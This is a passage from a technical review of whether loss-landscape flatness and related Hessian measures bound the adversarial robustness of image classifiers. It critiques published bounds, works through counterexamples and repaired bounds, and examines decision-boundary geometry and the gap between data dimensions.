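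A Taylor expansion then bounds the rise in the loss ℓ between the original image x and the altered image x′:

$$\ell(x')-\ell(x)\;\le\;\Delta\,\|w\|\,\|\nabla_w\ell\|+\frac{\Delta^2}{2}\,S+R$$

The first term comes from the slope of the loss and the second from its curvature, while R covers what remains. The slope is zero at a minimum, so Walter and colleagues drop the first term. They bound R through the third derivatives of the loss and, for a last layer with N weights, arrive at

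$$\ell(x')-\ell(x)\;\le\;\frac{C^2\varepsilon^2}{2r^2}\,S+\frac{N C^6\varepsilon^3}{24\,r^3}$$

Setting the right side equal to τ and solving for ε gives a safe radius. Where the quadratic term dominates, the radius is about (r/C)√(2τ/S), so cutting the sharpness to a quarter doubles it. The October 2025 preprint by Walter and colleagues gives a cube-root dependence instead, but only because its derivation divides the cubic equation by the wrong coefficient. As S approaches zero, the cubic term takes over and the radius levels off at

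$$\frac{r}{C^2}\left(\frac{24\,\tau}{N}\right)^{1/3}$$

Flattening the last layer beyond this point brings no gain. Doubling C cuts the limit to a quarter, so flatness cannot compensate for a feature extractor that maps similar images to very different features.

The printed bound also omits a factor of ‖w‖³ from its cubic term. The weight change in the proof has length Δ‖w‖, so the third-order remainder should contain that factor. For example, take a two-class model whose features are its two input values. The first value has a weight of 2,000 for one class and −2,000 for the other, and the second value has a weight of zero for both. If the input has length 1 and a first value of 0.01, the score difference is 40, so the loss, its slope and the relative sharpness are all practically zero. Changing the first value to −0.01, a move of length 0.02, raises the loss to 40, but the printed bound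 allows a rise of only about 0.000001. With the missing factor restored, the limiting radius shrinks as the weights grow, so flattening a network by enlarging its last layer does not guarantee a fixed radius.

The remaining conditions are demanding. Inputs must have length at most 1, which for CIFAR-10 can mean dividing pixel values by as much as 55. This shrinks the usual L2 attack bound from 0.5 to 0.009 and raises C by the same factor. C is also hard to obtain, since Walter and colleagues describe global Lipschitz constants as too coarse to be meaningful for deep networks and local ones as intractable to estimate accurately. They intend the bound to explain how sharpness affects sensitivity, not to serve as a tight guarantee in practice.

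### Why the guarantee is only local

Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness implies local but not global robustness. Relative sharpness describes the loss at one image. The bound limits the loss only within a small radius around that image, and the loss may rise steeply just outside it.

Flatness further out does not indicate safety either, because adversarial examples can lie in very flat regions. As the attacks progressed, sharpness peaked near the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero once the model was confidently wrong, as the closed form predicts.

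They also prove that multiplying the last layer's weights by α shrinks the Hessian exponentially in α at any correctly classified image, while the weights grow in proportion to α. Any sharpness measure that multiplies a power of the weights' size by a power of the Hessian's size therefore goes to zero as α grows. Walter and colleagues use this scaling in their experiments to vary sharpness without retraining. The scaling does not move the decision boundary, so the smallest input change that fools the model stays the same however flat the loss becomes. This supports the doubts of Stutz and colleagues about flatness of the ordinary loss.

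The link between confidence and flatness also holds for some losses other than cross-entropy. Walter and colleagues prove that, as confidence in the correct class grows, the last layer's Hessian vanishes for the Brier score, a squared error on the probabilities, and for common forms of focal loss, which gives easy examples less weight. Their proof does not cover label smoothing, which assigns some target probability to every class and so penalizes complete certainty.

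### The missing slope

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, disputes the step that drops the slope term from the bound. Training minimizes the average loss, so the average slope is zero at a minimum, but the slopes for individual images can still be large if they cancel. The average slope therefore doesn't show whether the individual slopes are small. The average curvature in the last layer, which the bound keeps, is informative because none of the curvatures is negative, so they cannot cancel.

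Opazo's counterexample has two classes and a single feature, which equals the input. All three training points have the input 1, but two belong to class 1 and the third to class 0. The training loss is lowest when the model gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, as it does with a weight of 0 for class 0 and log 2 (about 0.69) for class 1. At these weights, the slope of the loss with respect to the class-1 weight is −1/3 for each class-1 point and 2/3 for the class-0 point. These slopes add up to zero, although none of them is zero.

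Moving one of the class-1 points from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss from 0.4055 to 0.4078, an increase of 0.00232. The published bound allows an increase of 0.000011, which is too small by a factor of more than 210. The missing slope accounts for almost all of the difference. The loss changes by 0.231 per unit of input here, so a move of 0.01 changes it by about 0.00231. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the bound certifies a radius of 0.0299, but the increase in loss exceeds that tolerance after the input changes by only 0.00043. The example also meets the published theorem's high-confidence condition, since the predicted probability of the correct class is 2/3, which is more than one half.

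Identical inputs with conflicting labels are unusual in image data, but the problem remains without them, even when a network fits its training set well. Under cross-entropy, no finite weights make the slope exactly zero for an example with nonzero features, because greater confidence in the correct class always lowers the loss further. A confident network has small slopes, but it also has small curvature. In a two-class model that gives the correct class probability p, both shrink in proportion to 1 − p as p approaches 1. Growing confidence therefore does not make the dropped term negligible compared with the one that remains.

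### The same classifier with different sharpness

The second fault concerns S itself. Adding the same vector to every class's weights raises all the scores for an image by the same amount. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so every probability stays the same. The factor ‖w‖² changes, however, and can become as large as one likes. In the three-point example, this gives the following values:

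| Weights for the two classes | Relative sharpness S | Radius from the published bound, τ = 0.0001 | Actual safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.35 and 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.0415 | 0.00043 |
| 0 and 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.0299 | 0.00043 |
| 10 and 10.69 | 95 | 0.0014 | 0.00043 |

All three rows describe the same classifier. Opazo points out that a certificate can depend on the choices that distinguish the rows and still be valid, so this dependence is a separate fault from the missing slope. Such a certificate would be needlessly cautious for some versions of the classifier. Here all three radii are too large because the slope is also missing.

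Subtracting the average weight vector from every class's weights easily fixes this fault. It gives the smallest value of S that any such shift can produce, and all equivalent classifiers share that value. The full formula of Petzka and colleagues, which weights each block of the Hessian separately, is also unaffected by such shifts. The simplified product is only a loose upper bound on the full formula. On small transformers trained to do modular addition, Opazo found that even with the average subtracted, the product was more than 100 times the full value.

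The shift has little effect on image networks as people normally train and store them. In five CIFAR-10 ResNets, a standard type of image network, the uncentered product was initially 10% to 12% larger than the centered one, and the usual penalty on large weights then removed most of the difference. The effect is larger under a common convention that sets one class's weights to zero as a reference. This convention exactly doubles the measure when averaged over the possible reference classes.

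### The repaired bound

Opazo also derives a bound that avoids both faults. Let h be the features of an image, d a change to them, g the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and D the largest distance between any two classes' weight vectors. Then

$$\ell(h+d)-\ell(h)\;\le\;\|g\|\,\|d\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\,\|d\|^2$$

The curvature of the loss in any direction is the variance, under the model's predicted probabilities, of the class weights measured along that direction. This variance is at most a quarter of the squared range of those weights, and the range is at most D, so the curvature is at most D²/4 for all features. The proof therefore doesn't assume that the loss is at a minimum, and it has no third-order remainder. Adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves D and g unchanged.

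In the three-point example, the repaired bound allows a rise of 0.0023165 against an actual rise of 0.0023158. Solving it for a tolerance τ gives a safe radius in feature space:

$$\rho=\frac{2\tau}{\|g\|+\sqrt{\|g\|^2+D^2\tau/2}}$$

For τ = 0.0001 this is 0.00043, about 1/70 of the published radius. Dividing ρ by C gives a radius for the image, but C is still hard to find.

Relative sharpness does not appear in this bound. D²/4 is an upper limit on curvature over all possible features, and it can be high even where the loss around the actual image is very flat. The repair therefore makes the certificate valid but does not establish that low sharpness produces a large safe radius. The certified radius is larger when the slope at the image is smaller and the class weights are closer together.

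Opazo then checked how much the missing slope matters in trained networks, using the five CIFAR-10 ResNets on a common set of 2,048 test images. For each of the 10,240 pairs of network and image, the test moved the features in the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

| Size of the change relative to the features | Pairs whose loss rise exceeded the curvature term | Median ratio of slope term to curvature term | Median ratio of repaired bound to actual rise |
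|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.3% | 100% | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 1% | 98.34% | 1.06 | 38 |

With a tolerance of 0.10, a radius based on curvature alone allowed too large a rise in the loss for 24.43% of pairs. The repaired bound held in all 71,680 measurements, but it becomes loose as the change to the features grows. These tests alter the features directly, and there may be no image that produces the altered features. They show that the curvature-only certificate fails in feature space, but they don't measure how often an attack on the pixels would break it.

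The uncentered measure also causes problems when used in training. Opazo took 45 pairs of models with identical predictions, shifted the weights of one model in each pair so that its uncentered measure was 100 times larger, and trained both for one step with that measure in the objective. The predictions diverged in every pair. With the centered measure, they still matched almost to the limit of numerical precision. In longer CIFAR-10 runs, using the uncentered measure to push networks away from flat solutions lowered test accuracy on unaltered images by 10.6 percentage points on average, and accuracy recovered after the measure was removed.

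Opazo's paper dates from September 2026, and Walter and colleagues appear not to have published a reply as of early December. The objections remove the guarantee, but they don't settle whether flatter networks tend to be less sensitive in practice.

### Proofs that start from the first layer

A different line of proof avoids the feature extractor's Lipschitz constant by working at the first layer, where the weights multiply the pixels directly. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, write the network as a function of W₁x, where W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix. Let q be the gradient of the output f with respect to W₁x. The chain rule gives

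$$\nabla_{W_1}f=q\,x^\top,\qquad \nabla_x f=W_1^\top q$$

Both gradients contain q, so a network whose output responds weakly to the first layer's weights must also respond weakly to the pixels, unless W₁ is very large or x very small:

$$\|\nabla_x f\|\le\frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1}f\|$$

The link to flatness requires squared-error loss and a network that fits every training example exactly. The Hessian of ½(f − y)² has one part made of first derivatives and another multiplied by the error f − y. With a perfect fit the second part vanishes, and the trace of the Hessian equals the average squared gradient of f with respect to all the weights. For n training examples, this gives

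$$\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

Opazo's first objection does not apply here because each training example has zero loss, so the slope of its loss is zero without any cancellation between examples. Because the theorem requires zero loss, it does not cover cross-entropy, which most image classifiers use.

The layer-rescaling problem also affects this bound, because the bound depends on W₁. In the earlier two-weight network with output v·max(0, wx), the bound is 2 when both weights are 1, but 10,001 when w is 10 and v is 0.1. The squared input gradient at the training example is 1 in both cases. Ma and Ying reply that training rarely produces such unbalanced weights, because gradient descent approximately preserves the balance between neighbouring layers. In a network trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of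 clothing, the norm of W₁ rose from 1.03 to 2.26 within 20,000 steps and then barely changed.

The proof's intermediate step also offers a cleaner solution. It uses only the first layer's part of the trace, and multiplying that part by ‖W₁‖² gives essentially the first layer's relative sharpness. In the two-weight network, this version of the bound equals 1 in both cases, exactly the squared input gradient. Relative sharpness therefore controls sensitivity to the pixels more directly in the first layer than in the last, at least for squared-error loss and a perfect fit.

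*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) removes the rescaling problem more generally by treating all weight settings that a symmetry makes equivalent as a single point and measuring the curvature of the loss on the resulting smaller space. Flatness in this sense still bounds the average squared input gradient, though the constants depend on which weight setting one picks to represent each point. Miyagawa tested the bound on two-layer networks with four inputs and 25 training points. Of 32 training runs, 28 reached a close fit, and the bound held in all of them. The paper leaves cross-entropy as an open problem because the part of the Hessian that depends on the error does not disappear with that loss.

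The gradient may be small at a training image but grow a short distance away, so a small gradient there does not guarantee a safe radius around the image. Ma and Ying therefore assume that the output's gradient with respect to the weights does not grow too much when the weights change slightly. Because a small change to the input x can be rewritten as a change to the first-layer weights W₁, this assumption also limits the gradient with respect to the input at points near each training image.

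They combine this with a result about stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. Near a sharp minimum, the steps overshoot and drive the weights away, so SGD can settle only where the gradients are limited in size. In Miyagawa's version, a stable minimum has a flatness value of at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of each step. Higher learning rates and smaller batches therefore favour flatter minima. Ma and Ying observed a matching pattern in a fully connected network on FashionMNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The gradients with respect to weights and pixels rose and fell together, and both were smaller after training with high learning rates or small batches.

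Their final theorem limits how much the output can change within a given distance of a training image, which they describe as adversarial robustness. The bound is far too loose to certify anything. With a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 20, CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values and the remaining constants set to 1, the theorem's most favourable form allows the output to change by about 580 under an L2 attack of size 0.5. The outputs themselves are usually around 1. The theorem does indicate that flat weights lead to a smoother response to the pixels.

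It also covers only the surroundings of training images, whereas robust accuracy is measured on new images. Such results extend to test data only if most test images lie very close to a training image. Miyagawa makes a similar assumption to bound ordinary test error, and considers it plausible for tightly clustered data but restrictive for data that spread out in many dimensions. Photographs are probably spread out in this way at the distances that matter for attacks.

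### Robustness to both kinds of change

*Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022) proves that the predicted labels of training images stay the same when an attack changes the input and the weights also change, if both changes are small enough. The permitted weight change depends on how much of the output margin remains after the attack. If the margin is 1 and the attack can reduce it by up to 0.6, the weight change may reduce it by the remaining 0.4. In this proof, flatness and robustness both come from a large margin and low sensitivity, so they could be correlated across networks without either causing the other.

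Flatness also appears in proofs about non-adversarial shifts in the data, such as blur or noise. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2026) use flat minima and a bound on test error to explain why training on altered copies of images helps against these shifts. This kind of bound concerns the average error over a shifted set of images, which can be low even if every image has an adversarial example nearby. It therefore does not guarantee a radius around each image that is free of adversarial examples.

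Smoothness in the inputs may work against smoothness in the weights. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2021) studies the adversarial loss, which is harder to analyse because the worst-case image depends on the weights. For a linear classifier under an L2 bound, the worst-case image changes continuously with the weights. Under an L-infinity bound, it is at a corner of the permitted box and jumps to another corner when a weight changes sign, so the slope of the adversarial loss can jump too.

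For general models, Kanai and colleagues find that flattening the loss with respect to the input tends to increase their upper limit on how quickly the slope of the adversarial loss changes with the weights. If the loss is almost level around the worst-case image, a small change to the weights can move that worst case a long way. Because the finding concerns only an upper limit, it does not prove that networks with smoother responses to their inputs always have a sharper adversarial loss. Still, a training method that improves one kind of flatness may not improve the other.

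## Mathematical links among the three measures

Khachaturov and Mullins found their link between effective dimension and robustness only through experiments, and they called for a theory relating it to the loss landscape and the decision boundary. Parts of such a theory follow from the definitions. Flatness and effective dimension overlap because both come from the eigenvalues of the same Hessian. The boundary is connected to the Hessian mainly through the model's confidence, so weakly that the Hessian can change drastically without the boundary moving. The boundary can also move without changing the Hessian.

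### Two summaries of the same eigenvalues

The trace adds up the eigenvalues as they are, while effective dimension adds up λ/(λ + z), so no eigenvalue counts for more than 1. Three Hessians with the same trace can therefore have quite different effective dimensions:

| Eigenvalues | Trace | Effective dimension, z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 10, 1 and 0.01 | 111.01 | 2.41 |
| 111.01 and three zeros | 111.01 | 0.99 |
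| 27.75 four times | 111.01 | 3.86 |

The last two rows are the extremes. For a network with p weights, a trace of T and no negative eigenvalues,

$$\frac{T}{T+z}\;\le\;N_{\mathrm{eff}}\;\le\;\frac{pT}{T+pz}$$

The lower limit applies when all the curvature lies in one direction, and the upper limit when every direction has an equal share. The upper limit is always below T/z, so a network whose trace is far below z must have a low effective dimension. A low effective dimension doesn't imply a small trace, because a single eigenvalue counts as less than one dimension however large it is.

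The trace and the effective dimension also respond to different changes. In the first row, halving the largest eigenvalue cuts the trace by 45% but the effective dimension by only 0.4%. Removing the eigenvalue of 1 cuts the trace by 0.9% and the effective dimension by 21%. A training method that flattens only the steepest directions could make a network much flatter and leave its effective dimension almost unchanged. The two measures can also rank networks in opposite orders. A network with a single eigenvalue of 1,000 has a trace of 1,000 and an effective dimension of 1, while one with a hundred eigenvalues of 1 has a trace of 100 and an effective dimension of 50.

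How much the choice of z matters depends on the shape of the spectrum. Maddox and colleagues describe a typical trained network as having a few large eigenvalues, then a gap, then many near zero. Any z well inside such a gap gives about the same effective dimension. But *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports no gap in five small recurrent networks with 4,611 weights each. Apart from a few large eigenvalues, the spectrum decayed smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, so the number of flat directions depended on the threshold. If all 4,611 eigenvalues were spread evenly over those nine orders of magnitude, lowering z tenfold would add about 500 to the effective dimension.

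That paper also uses "effective dimensionality" to mean the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It was about 23 for the recurrent networks. For the first row of the table it is 1.22, half the value from MacKay's formula. Unlike MacKay's formula, the participation ratio has no constant z and stays the same if all the eigenvalues are multiplied by ten, so the two measures' values aren't comparable.

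In *Flatness is a False Friend*, Granziol (2020) argues that most eigenvalues must be zero or nearly so for feedforward networks. The argument limits the number of nonzero eigenvalues to a small multiple of the number of classes times the number of neurons. For one CIFAR-10 network with 16 million weights, this puts about 96% of the eigenvalues at zero. The derivation ignores the switching of the ReLUs, so the figure is better read as an estimate than as a strict bound. It still allows more than half a million nonzero eigenvalues, far more than the 100 or so that researchers usually compute.

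### How the boundary enters the Hessian

Take a classifier with two classes, and let F be the difference between their scores and p the probability of the first class. Under cross-entropy, the main part of the Hessian over n training images is

$$\frac1n\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\;\nabla_w F(x_i)\,\nabla_w F(x_i)^\top$$

For the last layer this is the whole Hessian. For the full network there is another part, which is proportional to the prediction errors.

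The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the class scores are equal, 0.105 when they differ by 2, and 0.000045 when they differ by 10. If a training set has 1,000 images with a score difference of 10 and one image on the boundary, all with gradients of the same length, the image on the boundary contributes 85% of the Hessian's trace. The Hessian therefore depends mostly on the images about which the model is least certain.

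This link to the boundary is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, certainty depends on the difference between class scores, while an attacker has to cover a distance in pixels. Second, with three or more classes, the confidence term in the closed form for relative sharpness does not always peak at the boundary. It is 0.5 where two classes tie at 50% each, but 0.66 for an image with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, which is not on the boundary.

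In *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary*, Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues (2023) studied the directions of the Hessian's eigenvectors as well as its eigenvalues. They trained small networks, with around 100,000 weights, on five artificial data sets of points in a plane, a classic set of flower measurements, and subsets of handwritten digits. For points across the plane, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the predicted class as the label. They measured the cosine of the angle between this gradient and each Hessian eigenvector.

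For points at the boundary, the cosine with a leading eigenvector was usually close to 1 or −1, and its sign flipped from one side to the other. Random directions in weight space gave cosines of around 0.01. In a data set with three classes, the first two eigenvectors each matched the boundary between a different pair of classes. The formula above explains much of this, because images near the boundary dominate the sum and their gradients therefore largely determine the leading eigenvectors. The sign changes because the loss gradient points along ∇F on one side of the boundary and against it on the other.

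The evidence is mostly numerical. Sabanayagam and colleagues supplement it with a Taylor expansion around a minimum where both the loss and its slope are exactly zero. Cross-entropy never reaches such a minimum with finite weights. The expansion relates a gradient's alignment with the eigenvectors to the resulting rise in loss, but they connect that rise to the boundary only informally.

### A complex boundary can look flat

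Sabanayagam and colleagues also argue that a more complex boundary needs more eigenvectors to describe it. To produce complex boundaries, they started training either from unusually large weights or from weights that already fitted random labels. They call the second method adversarial initialization, though it involves no attack. As a measure of complexity they used the share of eigenvectors whose average alignment with the training gradients exceeds a small threshold. The three-class data gave these averages over five runs:

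| Starting weights | Boundary | Share of aligned eigenvectors | Trace | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | simplest | 0.055 | 0.176 | 0.114 |
| Large | somewhat more complex | 0.114 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Fitted to random labels | most complex | 0.156 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Measured by trace, the network with the most complex boundary was almost sixty times flatter than the ordinary one. The order was the same on Digits, where the trace averaged 0.95 after the random-label start and 6.29 after ordinary training, although the trace after ordinary training varied widely between runs.

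Effective dimension would not have done better at z = 1. By the inequality above, it is at most 0.003 for the random-label network, while for the ordinary network it is at least 0.10 from the largest eigenvalue alone. A much smaller z might reverse this order. The traces are probably low because the networks' predictions are confident. On the three-class data, the random-label networks had weights five times as large as the ordinary ones, and Sabanayagam and colleagues note that the worst minima had also been trained for the most epochs.

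Boundary complexity also differs from distance to the boundary. On a checkerboard pattern, ordinary training gave a fairly straight boundary close to the data, while pretraining on a related pattern gave a more winding boundary with a wider margin. Both Hessians had two outlying eigenvalues, and the share of aligned eigenvectors barely differed, so Sabanayagam and colleagues had to estimate the margin to distinguish the two networks. They used the leading eigenvector to pick the training point nearest the boundary and then searched for a boundary point close to it. They did not run adversarial attacks on any of their networks, so these results do not directly measure robustness.

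### From flat weights to boundary distance

Under squared-error loss, flatness has a firmer connection to the input space. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, extend the first-layer argument of Ma and Ying to networks with several outputs. Their main measure is maximum local sensitivity, the fastest rate at which the outputs can change as the input moves away from a training image, averaged over the images. If the network fits its n training images perfectly, then

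$$\text{sensitivity}\;\le\;\|W_1\|\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\frac{1}{\|x_i\|^2}}\;\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(H)}$$

where W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix. The bound holds approximately when the training loss is merely small.

This leads to an estimate of boundary distance. Suppose the training targets are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A perfect fit then makes the score difference exactly 1 for every training image and every rival class. If the outputs change by at most σ per unit of input, the score difference changes by at most √2 σ per unit, so the boundary is at least about 0.71/σ away. This minimum is about 0.71 for σ = 1 and 1.41 for σ = 0.5. Flatter weights therefore raise the minimum estimated distance, provided the first layer's weights do not grow. The estimate treats the network as linear between the image and the boundary, so it doesn't guarantee a safe radius.

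Chen and colleagues also bound the volume ratio, which compares a tiny region around an image with the region of outputs it maps to. With ten outputs, the bound scales with the fifth power of the trace, so halving the trace divides the bound by 32. They could not bound a third quantity, local dimensionality, which describes how evenly the network responds to different input directions. Local dimensionality is a participation ratio, so it depends only on the relative sizes of the responses, whereas flatness limits their overall strength. For example, a network with squared responses of 4 and 1 in two directions has a local dimensionality of 1.47, and a network that is ten times less sensitive, with squared responses of 0.04 and 0.01, has the same value.

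In experiments on CIFAR-10 with squared-error loss, higher learning rates and smaller batches led to lower sharpness, lower sensitivity and smaller volumes. In one setting, sharpness stopped falling after about 50,000 steps but the volume kept shrinking, so something other than flatness was also affecting it. Across sets of 100 networks, sensitivity always rose with sharpness, but in some sets it was negatively correlated with its own bound because of the factor ‖W₁‖. The correlations between relative sharpness and these measures were not significant, and some were negative, which is evidence against using a single layer to represent a whole network.

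Chen and colleagues also compared 181 pretrained vision transformers, all trained with cross-entropy loss. They recomputed sharpness with squared-error loss because the cross-entropy values were too close to zero to distinguish the models. Networks with lower adaptive sharpness tended to have lower sensitivity relative to the size of the input, though one model family and two other networks were clear exceptions. The correlation disappeared without the adjustments for the size of the weights and inputs.

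### Scaling the scores

Multiplying all of a network's scores by a positive constant doesn't move the decision boundary, but it changes the probabilities and therefore the Hessian of the loss. Training with cross-entropy can increase the scores without limit, while training with squared error pulls them toward fixed targets.

With two classes, the last layer's Hessian for a single image has only one nonzero eigenvalue:

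$$\lambda(s)=2\,p_s(1-p_s)\,\|\phi\|^2,\qquad p_s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-sm}}$$

Here m is the original score difference and φ the features. Multiplying the last layer's weights by s multiplies the scores by s and does not change φ. The table below uses m = 2, ‖φ‖² = 10, z = 1 and an image at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The thickness values hold when the score difference changes at a constant rate along a line long enough to cover the whole range, with α = 0 and β = 0.75.

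| Quantity | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 1.2 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the predicted class | 73% | 88% | 92% | 99.995% |
| Trace | 3.93 | 2.10 | 1.53 | 0.0009 |
| Effective dimension | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.0009 |
| Relative sharpness, in units of the original ‖w‖² | 0.98 | 2.10 | 2.20 | 0.023 |
| Boundary thickness | 1.95 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Boundary distance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

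Between s = 0.5 and s = 5, the trace falls by a factor of more than 4,000 and the effective dimension by a factor of almost 900, but an attacker still needs exactly the same change to the image. Boundary curvature also stays constant, for the same reason as the distance to the boundary.

As the last layer's scale s increases, relative sharpness first rises and then falls, because larger weights raise it and greater confidence lowers it. It peaks near s = 1.2 in this example and approaches zero when s is very small or very large, so a low value can mean that the model is either almost undecided or almost certain. The trace over all layers can also rise at first, because scaling the last layer by s multiplies the squared gradients with respect to earlier weights by s².

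Tying z to the size of the weights corrects for their size but not for confidence. In the Bayesian reading, z is the inverse of the weights' prior variance, so it could reasonably be divided by s² when the weights are multiplied by s. Effective dimension then becomes 0.50, 0.68, 0.69 and 0.022 for the four columns, rising and falling with relative sharpness.

Scaling up the scores makes the last layer flatter but the boundary thinner, because thickness depends on probabilities. If flat weights and thick boundaries both indicate robustness, they should go together. Among networks that differ mainly in confidence, the two measures would rank robustness in opposite orders, and neither would be related to boundary distance.

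Confidence can also distort the robustness figures used to validate a proxy, because the input gradient that PGD follows shrinks toward zero along with the Hessian as confidence grows. Raising s from 1 to 5 makes this gradient about 500 times smaller, even though the scores become five times steeper. If the gradient rounds to zero, as in the CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein examined, a very confident network may appear both flat and robust even though its boundary is no further away than before.

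Ordinary training choices produce similar effects. Granziol trained a linear classifier on handwritten digits with increasing penalties on large weights. As the penalty increased, sharpness, measured by the largest eigenvalue, rose from 12.3 to 15.8, and accuracy on held-out images rose from 93.5% to 94.1%. Small neural networks showed the same pattern. In another comparison, an optimizer that averages the weights during training reached a solution about 30 times sharper than plain SGD did, again with better accuracy on new images. These results concern only unaltered inputs. A penalty on the weights also changes the boundary, so the results do not isolate the effect of scaling.

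One remedy is to normalize the scores before computing the loss. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* shows that even adaptive sharpness falls towards zero as the scores of a perfect linear classifier grow. The paper therefore also reports sharpness after dividing each image's scores by their standard deviation across classes, so their overall scale has no effect. This normalization also discards information, because with two classes the normalized scores differ by exactly 2 for every image, however far it is from the boundary. With ten classes, no probability can exceed about 76%. Walter and colleagues would prefer to assess the feature extractor separately from the classifier's confidence, but leave the design of such a measure to future work.

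### Moving the boundary without changing the Hessian

For the opposite case, suppose every image has a grey border whose pixels always equal 0.5, and a linear two-class model gives two of these pixels the weights u and −u. Their contributions cancel on every training and test image, so u affects neither the predictions nor the loss. The Hessian is the average of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over the images x, where p is the predicted probability of one class. It does not depend on u, so the trace, the largest eigenvalue and the effective dimension are the same for every u.

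An attacker can change the border. Suppose the score difference is 2 and the distance to the boundary is 1 when u = 0. When u = 1,000, brightening one border pixel by 0.001 and darkening the other by the same amount brings the score difference to zero. Each change is about a quarter of one brightness step, and the distance to the boundary is now 0.0014. No measure based on the Hessian's eigenvalues alone can distinguish these two cases, but relative sharpness can, because the squared size of the weights grows about 500,000-fold. This example is another reason why the proofs that start from the first layer need the factor ‖W₁‖.

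A penalty on large weights would drive u to zero here, but training only partly prevents such cases because real images vary far less than their number of pixels allows.

### The dimension of the data

CIFAR-10 images have an ambient dimension of 3,072, the number of values in each image, but their intrinsic dimension is much lower. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimate it at between 9 and 32, depending on the method, and argue that this gap makes imperceptible attacks possible. A network can learn from the training images where the decision boundary should run among similar images, but they provide almost no information about where it should run in the thousands of remaining directions.

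Their theorem concerns a network with two layers, two classes and data in k clusters. Each cluster varies in d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions, and the gap is g = D − d. Each cluster also has a random shift with standard deviation τ in every coordinate. The cluster centres must be nearly perpendicular to one another, the noise must be small, and training on unaltered data must have converged. The network then classifies typical new points correctly with high probability. With high probability there is also an attack that leaves the data's own directions and changes the label, with a size of the order of

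$$\frac{d}{c\sqrt{k\,g\,\tau^2}}\;\;\text{(L2)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d\sqrt{2\log(2g)}}{c\,g\,\tau}\;\;\text{(L-infinity)}$$

where c is the share of clusters that belong to the rarer class.

If the number of pixels grows while the total length of the shifts stays about the same, τ² shrinks in proportion to 1/D. The L2 size then levels off, but the L-infinity size goes to zero because the attacker can spread the change over more pixels. Raising the gap from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers the L-infinity size about eightfold. Both expressions are upper limits on the size of the smallest successful attack, so they establish vulnerability but can't certify robustness.

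The mechanism resembles that of the grey border. Part of each first-layer weight vector points away from the data's own directions. On training images, this part adds nearly the same amount for every member of a cluster, so it works like an extra constant. Training keeps this part because the constant is useful, and an attacker can exploit it. Haldar and colleagues point out that in an earlier model, where the data lay exactly in a flat subspace, this part disappears once training converges, so the weakness there comes from large starting weights and unfinished training. In their own model, the weakness remains after convergence.

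They tested the idea by adding grey borders to handwritten digits, which adds pixels but no information. Wider borders reduced the L2 change needed to fool the network, until the effect levelled off as the theorem predicts. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. Going from 64 to 320 pixels a side increased the number of input values from 12,288 to 307,200 but barely changed the estimated intrinsic dimension. The networks became more vulnerable to L-infinity PGD.

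Haldar and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that adversarial training helps because its altered images spread out in every direction and so close the gap. This interpretation would also explain why adversarial training needs so much data. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers, likewise reports that a robust model needs more training examples when its inputs have more dimensions, though most of the proofs it covers assume very simple artificial data.

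The dimension gap is a property of the data, so it is the same for every network trained on CIFAR-10 and cannot rank them, whereas effective dimension counts directions in the weights of one trained network. In a simulation by Haldar and colleagues with 2,000 ambient dimensions, networks became more robust as the data's intrinsic dimension rose, but Khachaturov and Mullins associate robustness with a lower effective dimension. The grey border also affects the two measures differently. In the linear model, any number of constant border pixels adds at most one direction that the data can determine, because their weights affect the output only through their sum. Each new pixel still widens the dimension gap and gives an attacker another value to change.

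## Measurements of boundaries and loss inside trained networks

Theory suggests that an attacker can exploit the many directions in which training images hardly vary. Several researchers have looked for these weaknesses in trained networks by locating the decision boundary around individual test images or by following the loss along an attack. Most of them examined only a few networks in detail, so their results are better evidence of where boundaries lie than of which property predicts robustness.

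### How many directions lead to a nearby boundary

The most detailed distance measurements come from Paiton and colleagues. For each image x, their search for successive perpendicular directions looks for changes δ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{L(x+\delta)}+\kappa\,\|\delta\|$$

where L is the cross-entropy loss and κ sets the penalty on length. The first term favours changes that make the model wrong, and the second favours short ones.

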